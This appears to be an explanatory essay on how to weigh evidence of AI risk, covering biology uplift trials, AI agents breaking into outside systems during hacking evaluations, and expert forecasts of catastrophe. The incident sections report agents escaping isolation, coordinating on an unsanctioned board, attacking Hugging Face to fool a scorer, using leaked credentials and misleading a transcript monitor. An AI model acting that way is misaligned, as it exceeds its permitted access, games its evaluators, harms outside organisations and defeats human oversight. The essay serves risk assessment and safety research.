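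To find out what a model adds, researchers run a randomised uplift trial. They set everyone the same task, let chance decide who may use the model, and compare the results. Random assignment means that the groups should differ in skill and motivation only by luck. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper, call the quantity of interest "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They measure it as a ratio:

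U = performance with the model / performance without it.

They also want a third condition in which the model works alone, because a high score in the assisted group may only mean that people copied the model's answers.

Organisations use the word "uplift" inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND, an American research institute, applies it to any improvement in human performance, while AISI uses it with bad actors and harmful tasks in mind. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants.

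### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) made up the core sequence, and the researchers registered completion of all three as their main outcome before the trial began.

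A statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and large language models. The second group could use the frontier models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models, but nobody taught them laboratory technique or gave them a protocol. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

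In the group with models, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that interval corresponds to a success rate with models of about 1.6% to 17%. The result is therefore compatible with models hindering novices, making no difference, or more than doubling their chance of success. "No significant difference" means only that the data don't rule out models making no difference.

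The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the group with models had succeeded at twice the internet group's rate, with ten successes instead of four, the same statistical test would have given a P value of about 0.14, above the usual limit of 0.05.

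### Partial progress and the later estimate

Other results from the trial slightly favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate successes would be, because participants had to complete a task's earlier steps to reach its later ones.

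Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with the data. They estimate that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the Bayesian model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. The estimate for the whole core sequence is slightly lower, at 1.32. They carried out this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and choosing a method at that stage gives researchers more ways to arrive at an effect. However, they checked several versions of the model and got broadly similar pooled estimates.

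They conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. Whether that is right depends on what counts as substantial. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers stop reporting "no significant difference" as reassurance and use equivalence tests instead. In an equivalence test, researchers decide beforehand how large an uplift would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything that large. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example. The laboratory trial passes at that limit, since the upper end of its interval is 2.62, but it fails if the limit is a doubling, which someone worried about a pandemic could reasonably choose.

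### How strict a trial should be

Researchers disagree about which statistical error an uplift trial should guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues think overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and would accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the acceptable chance of a false alarm at 0.5% for new causal claims. This makes sense for a scientific literature in which many findings don't replicate. In a safety decision, the stricter threshold would make a real uplift easier to miss unless the trial was also much larger. A developer can avoid some of this conflict by looking at the upper end of the confidence interval, whether or not the result is statistically significant.

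*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot, rejects hypothesis testing for uplift studies altogether. It recommends describing in detail how a model changes what people do, arguing that regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer. Developers do face a similar decision, because they must choose whether to apply stronger safeguards to a model. Still, a second look at the laboratory trial showed that detailed records can be more useful than the headline result.

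*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had suggested that people failed the DNA task mainly because they lacked practice. In the group with models, 60 people ordered materials and 56 of them ordered the right DNA fragments, but only 12 of them made the right product. However, many of the 56 had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. By the last attempt, only 29 people were using both the right fragments and a method that could work. The success rate at the manual stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

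Bad advice from the models explains part of this. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written questions, so a new trial might find more uplift. But the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, in which case better advice would help the others less than the 41% would imply. Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed an old trial, and only a new one could show what novices achieve in a laboratory with the newer models.

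### Trials on screens and on paper

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with models of the same generation. Their novices answered difficult biology questions and did programming tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The most obvious explanation is that the tasks differed, since these participants never had to keep cells alive. The trial was also less strict. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between using models and going without, and 47 others did the programming tasks.

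Trials of the same virus-related work can have different results depending on whether they assess a written plan or a finished product. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an AISI study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with a model would have. If half of the internet group had succeeded, about 82% of the group with a model would have.

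Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, also studied written plans, in this case for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested a model before its release. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. They rated the instruction in some of the plans written with its help as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. A model can give excellent instructions and still add little if people can find equally useful ones elsewhere.

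One group in the study wrote a plan with public tools on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The researchers attribute the improvement to the model, but people often improve a plan when they return to it, and no group revised its plan without the model. The comparison therefore can't separate the two causes. The other comparison, between people who had the model from the start and people who had only public tools, avoids this problem.

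METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot trial of ordinary research work with models from 2026. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had an AI model, so this figure measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not how much either helps compared with no AI.

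### Choosing the baseline

A model's marginal risk can be large or small depending on the baseline. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt the same dangerous task, and 40 succeed with a new model. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Successes without the new model | Added by the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1 | 39 | 40 |
| Internet | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| The developer's older model | 30 | 10 | 1.3 |
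| A rival's current model | 38 | 2 | 1.05 |

A developer could truthfully say that its model multiplies novices' success by 40, or that it adds 5%. The rival's model is a reasonable baseline for deciding on this one release, because novices who can't get the new model could use the rival's. That assumes the rival's model stays on the market and is just as easy to misuse.

The rival can make the same argument. If novices always use the best model available, withdrawing only the rival's model would change nothing, since all 40 would still succeed with the new one. Withholding only the new model would prevent two successes. If both companies held back their models, novices would use the older model and only 30 would succeed. The two models together are therefore responsible for ten extra successes, but a company that assesses only its own model would find at most two.

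A baseline that rises with each release can hide growth over time in the same way. If eight releases took the number of successes from 10 to 40, the average increase per release was about 19%. If the increases were even, a rule that allowed any model adding less than 25% to the best one available would have allowed all eight, even though the total quadrupled. Comparing every model with the internet without AI would reveal the growth.

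However, that fixed baseline is becoming artificial. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now display, and four people in their internet group still reported occasionally using AI tools. Excluding these four did not change the conclusions. But if people in a control group use AI secretly, the measured uplift shrinks, and it will probably get harder to find and supervise people who work without AI.

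The baseline also includes what the attacker already has. CSIS compares an attacker's skills, money and equipment to rungs on a ladder, to which AI can add more. A model that explains uranium enrichment brings a person without centrifuges no closer to a bomb, but it might help a state that already has them. A trial with students therefore provides little evidence about how much a model would help experts.

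The ratio U is infinite when nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model makes a new kind of harm possible, but in a small trial it could equally be due to chance. If none of 76 people had succeeded without models and one of 77 had succeeded with them, that one success would make U infinite, even though the true success rate without models could still be almost 4%.

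### From a measured effect to a harm

Even a large, well-measured uplift is an effect on a task, and the task is seldom the harm itself. Imagine a persuasion trial in which talking to a model changes the minds of 12 people in 100, and reading a leaflet changes the minds of 6. The model is twice as persuasive, but the trial doesn't show whether the new opinions are false, whether they last, or whether anyone acts on them. A health service could use the same persuasive ability to promote vaccination. The harm also depends on how many people the model reaches, and CSIS points out that AI can produce propaganda without supplying an audience for it. At these rates, if the model talks to 10,000 people and the leaflet reaches a million, the model changes 1,200 minds and the leaflet changes 60,000.

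Participants in the laboratory trial didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate steps into one project, and Hong and colleagues warn against extending their results to someone who would have to do all of that. They also warn against treating the results as a worst case, since later models and better tools might help more. Paid volunteers may also differ from attackers, and an average over 77 people is weak evidence about the most capable person in a much larger population.

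An assessor who wants to turn uplift into an estimate of risk also has to know how many people would attempt an attack and what else could stop them. If 20 people a year each attempted one attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a fourfold uplift would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 0.02 to 0.08 a year.

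## Evidence from incidents

An incident requires less inference than an uplift trial, because the harm, or an attempt at it, has already happened. If an AI agent (a model that can use tools to act over many steps) has broken into one company's systems, such break-ins are possible under at least some conditions.

An assessor can't work out a rate from a single case without also counting the occasions on which the same thing could have happened and didn't. After OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed break-ins by their models in July 2026, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". The cases are also weak evidence of harm on a larger scale. The agents obtained passwords and private data, and anyone who infers from this that agents could cause a catastrophe still has to argue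 for the steps in between.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when agents it had meant to isolate broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, which reached private database records and code repositories. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

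OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact the report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also had to rely on AI agents for most of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they expect that some errors remain.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used a security company's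 leaked credentials to enter that company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another outside system.

### From cases to rates

The same incidents can yield very different rates, depending on what the assessor divides by.

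| Count | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Anthropic runs | 141,006 test runs searched in July | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 Anthropic runs, including the January case | About 481 million transcripts searched later | 1 in 69 million |
| About 700 OpenAI agents | About 1,200 agents on the message board | 58% |
| About 700 OpenAI agents | All agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% |

The second search included many transcripts from work that gave a model no opportunity or reason to attack anyone, so the 3,000-fold drop in the rate between the two searches doesn't mean Anthropic's models became 3,000 times safer. To learn how readily a model attacks when it can, an assessor would divide by the number of runs in which the model could reach a real outside system and had some reason to break in. Nobody has published that number, but it is probably much smaller than 141,006, which would make the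 rate under those conditions much higher than 1 in 23,500.

For the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues say only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 20,000 in the table is an assumption. They also found that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board before the attack joined in. Those decisions weren't independent, because the agents read one another's messages and gave one another assignments. Anthropic's four incidents aren't independent either, because they all took place in test environments built by the same outside partner.

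### A test with a denominator

AISI ran its test with live internet access in the same month. According to the institute's post, quoted by Cyber Daily, agents took unsanctioned action against outside targets in 10 of 122 runs, for a total of 19 actions. Agents therefore made such attempts in 8% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm.

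The 8% rate is also an average over several models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that most of the behaviour came from an agent powered by Mythos 5, and that one powered by GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple of such actions. Suppose AISI had tested six models about 20 times each, and Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs in which the behaviour occurred. Its rate would be 45%, and four of the models would have a rate of zero. The 8% average would not help a company choose between the models.

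Nor does the rate carry over to ordinary use. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, lists some of the factors that AISI thought might have contributed: the institute had disabled some of the models' safeguards, had supplied internet access deliberately, and hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The task itself was to hack something. For a rate in ordinary use, an assessor would need three quantities:

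P(harmful act gets through) = P(conditions like the test) × P(attempt, given those conditions) × P(safeguards miss it).

If one ordinary session in 100,000 resembled AISI's test, the model attempted a harmful act in about 8% of those sessions, and safeguards missed a tenth of the attempts, harmful acts would get through in about 8 sessions in 100 million, or 80 in a billion. Only the 8% is an estimate from the test. The other two rates are invented, and changing either could move the result by several orders of magnitude.

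Anthropic and OpenAI have reported some evidence about the last quantity. When Anthropic ran its three main incidents through the filters on its public products, the cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifier that checks its coding agent's actions would have blocked two. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company's production guardrails would have detected that attack as unsafe. Both companies were checking their own safeguards against attacks they already knew about. Anthropic also found that a monitor which reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

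### Disposition or configuration

In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). Anthropic had told the models that nothing outside the test was real, and designers of hacking exercises often include realistic details, so such details were weak evidence that a target was real. The models also pursued only the task they had been given. Fortune (2026) quotes a similarly mild reading of the OpenAI case from Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account and said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, the remedy is better isolation and clearer instructions.

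Others think the models' dispositions were also at fault. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

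Comparing the cases weakens the claim that misconfiguration explains them all. OpenAI's agents circumvented the controls that separated them from the internet, Anthropic's used a connection left open by mistake, and AISI's had access by design. But all three sets of agents were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards. Many of OpenAI's agents also had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, which Wijk and colleagues think drove them to look for ways to cheat. The test conditions could still explain much of the behaviour.

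Testers can separate the two explanations by holding the set-up fixed and changing the evidence or the model. If a model attacked only because it mistook a real target for a simulated one, good evidence that the target was real should stop it. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to publishing the package. When such evidence was added, the model said that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it continued to act outside the test in about 45% of reruns with or without the evidence. It abandoned that route only when told directly that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

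Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already recognised that its target was a real company, so further evidence of this made almost no difference. Its main error was to assume that it had permission, which clearer instructions could largely correct. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which it interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was only reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the share to zero. With Mythos 5, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

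Anthropic also put different models into a simulated version of the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. A shared set-up can't easily explain so large a gap. The rates themselves are less reliable, because the automated auditor that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. In a separate test on ordinary programming work, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 never did, so an instruction to hack isn't the whole explanation either.

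By September Anthropic had withdrawn its July interpretation of the incidents. It now attributed them partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements about them.

The OpenAI case is harder to settle. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators need to run every model involved again in similar situations and find out how often comparable behaviour occurred in training. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had withdrawn it, and their remit did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. One clue comes from Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of Anthropic's production models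 attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38% of runs.

The danger is real whether the incidents are attributed to faulty configuration or to the model's disposition, because a break-in needs both an opening and a model that uses it. If 1 test in 1,000 has an accidental opening and a model exploits 30% of these openings, break-ins occur in 3 tests in 10,000. Halving either number halves the risk. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and also that a model should behave well when isolation fails. The two explanations differ in where to expect the next incident, since a configuration fault affects only the systems that have it, while a disposition goes with the model to every customer who uses it.

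### How incidents come to light

The number of known incidents depends on how hard people look for them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its July report had not noticed the break-ins. The January case stayed hidden until August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked.

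Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in a year and finds 80% of them, while another has 60 and finds 10%, and both publish all they find. The public sees 16 incidents at the first company and 6 at the second, and may wrongly conclude that the second is safer. Publicity can also make the risk look larger than it is. Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who suspected the developers of a stunt to show off their models' power. AISI's results make that less plausible, since AISI has no model to sell.

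Minor incidents are less likely than serious ones to become public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived their operators, or both. The count shows that such behaviour extended beyond the cases reported in the news, but estimating how common it was would also require the number of tasks the agents performed.

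Incident databases inherit these gaps, and they sometimes record early explanations that are later revised. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an online incident monitor, attributes the Anthropic cases to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. The entry doesn't represent the OECD's official view, and it dates from about a week before Anthropic revised that explanation. A tally of causes from such a database would partly be a tally of developers' initial explanations.

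### Near misses

Near misses, events that could have led to harm but didn't, can give warning before an accident, as in the layered release described earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to an internal software repository, where they were also leaving one another messages. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, replaced the repository with a fresh copy and restarted its experiments on 7 July. By the next day agents were communicating through the new copy, since the replacement had removed their old messages but not whatever had led them to look for a way to communicate.

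These warnings look obvious now because an accident followed. To judge how much alarm they justified at the time, an assessor would need to know how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident.

AISI's 19 failed actions are also near misses. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 19 failures would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 15%. The failures don't establish that real targets can withstand such agents, let alone more capable ones.

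A near miss can also be too reassuring, because a single good outcome, like a single bad one, is a poor guide to how often that outcome occurs. In July Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model had stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. When the company later reran the model from around that point, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time.

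### A record without catastrophe

Assessors also treat the absence of incidents as evidence. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

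A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when an incident would have been more likely to come to light. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% estimate that a model is reckless, and that a reckless model would have a 50% chance of causing a visible incident within those weeks, while a safe model would cause none. A clean record then lowers the estimate to about 5%. If a reckless model had only a 2% chance of causing a visible incident, a clean record would lower the estimate only to 9.8%. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January, before METR's review, and nobody knew. That happened in a test, so METR's statement about public use was correct, but it shows that an incident can go unnoticed.

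Even a complete incident record provides little evidence about the probability of rare, severe harm. Three years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above about 63%. Three such years would occur 97% of the time if the yearly risk were 1%, and 99.97% of the time if it were 0.01%, so the record hardly helps in choosing between those two estimates.

Counting conversations instead of years makes the safety record look far longer. A billion harmless conversations are good evidence about harms that any conversation could cause, such as bad medical advice, as long as someone would have noticed those harms. They are weak evidence about an attack that needs a skilled group with a plan, because few or none of them involved such a group. Most of the record also comes from older models, which may have been unable to carry out the attack.

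## Evidence from expert judgement and forecasts

A few years without a catastrophe can't show whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.01%, so people who want a number for the worst outcomes often ask experts. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" (Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). "P(doom)" is short for "probability of doom".

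Such a figure is a credence, a person's degree of belief. Nobody can obtain it by counting past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations, accepts such percentages as statements of subjective confidence but warns that reading them like lottery odds creates an illusion of precision.

A credence also needs a defined event and a deadline. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortened the period of Hubinger's estimate from ten years to about four. If the risk were 10% over ten years and the same every year, the risk over four years would be 1 − 0.9^0.4, or about 4%.

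### Betting and calibration

One way to test a person's credence is to ask what bet they would accept. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should think £10 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it happens. Nobody could collect winnings after human extinction, but a person worried about it can be paid in advance. A sceptic gives them £100 now, and they repay a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still here. If they give extinction within that time a 10% chance, the fair repayment is £100/0.9, or about £111 before interest. That adds only about 1.1% a year, and doubts about whether they will repay could easily affect the terms more than the risk of extinction does.

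The other test is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the events they call 10% likely actually happen. Testing this takes many forecasts, because a single outcome provides little evidence. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction over some period at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the period, the listener should still give the first forecaster a 47% chance of having been right.

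The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested forecasters by having them predict measurable outcomes by a deadline, then waiting to see whether they were right. Harford points out that this doesn't work well for predictions of human extinction. Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters ranging from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The smaller disasters are observable and might provide evidence about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. But a good record of forecasting small disasters would only weakly support these figures if the largest disasters have different causes.

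### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Some experts estimate a risk by breaking it into parts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used six premises to estimate the probability that humanity permanently loses control to power-seeking AI systems by 2070. He gave each premise a credence, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
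|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
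| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for the fifth premise applies only if the earlier premises are true, including that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith rounded the product of the premises' probabilities to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

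Small changes to the probabilities of the premises have a large combined effect. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result to 12%. When Carlsmith used low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

The method may also bias the answer downward, because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the product. Carlsmith checked this with a three-premise version (65% × 35% × 20%) and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The product also leaves out catastrophes that don't follow this exact path, so if the credences are right, it is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

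An advantage of the chain is that a critic can disagree with one part of it. A reader who thinks progress since 2021 has made the first premise 95% likely can change that number alone and get 7.5%. Hubinger's estimate can't be adjusted this way because it is a single figure.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates carried the uncertainty about each premise through such a chain and reached a best estimate of about 1.6%. He argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Participants in an online discussion, *Dissolving AI Risk*, questioned his choice of average.

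The choice of average matters a great deal. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.2%, and we think exactly one of them is right, with equal probability. The ordinary average is 10.1%, while the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 2%. The overall chance of catastrophe is 10.1%, even though there is an even chance that the true risk is 0.2%. "The risk is probably low" and "the risk is about 10%" can therefore both be true, but someone comparing expected losses needs the ordinary average.

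### Tournaments and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and others made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) reports their forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

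The superforecasters thought a catastrophe short of extinction was considerably more likely than extinction itself. According to The Irish Times, they gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of the population by the end of the century. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, although the organisers paid those who persuaded others. The two groups' credentials don't settle the disagreement, because the AI experts knew the technology better and the superforecasters had better forecasting records, though on other kinds of question.

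AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The group collected answers to the next survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power as 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These figures cover both extinction and outcomes in which people survive without power.

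The wording of a question can change the answers by decades. In the same survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but they gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The definitions differ slightly, but even AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large.

Only about 10% of the nearly 20,000 researchers invited to the survey replied. The share of all invited researchers who would put the risk at 25% or more could therefore be anywhere from about 3%, if none of those who didn't reply would, to about 93%, if all of them would. The true share is probably far from either extreme, but the replies alone can't show where it lies. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. AI Impacts defends its methods in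 an *FAQ*, which says misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's robustness.

Smaller collections of opinion have stronger selection effects. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and another at 10% or more. The interviewers found participants through their own contacts and acknowledge that the group isn't representative.

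Surveys that report only percentages also leave out people who decline to give one. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

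A forecast of AI risk may already include the chance that governments adopt the policy it is supposed to inform. A commenter on Hanania's article *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suggests that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to restrict AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 2% with new rules and 20% without them, and is 90% sure that the rules will come. The overall forecast is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If a government dropped the rules because 3.8% seemed low, the forecaster's estimate would rise to 20%. Officials therefore need a separate forecast for each policy they are considering.

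### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI and found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Many respondents didn't fit neatly into a "worried" or "unworried" camp. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

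The least worried respondents tended to know the least about AI safety research. Overall, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as gaining resources. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about AI safety. The sample may also have affected the result, because most of its safety researchers, who were under a tenth of all respondents, came from one fellowship programme. Field's correlation is consistent with all of these explanations, and even if learning the arguments does cause worry, the arguments could still be wrong.

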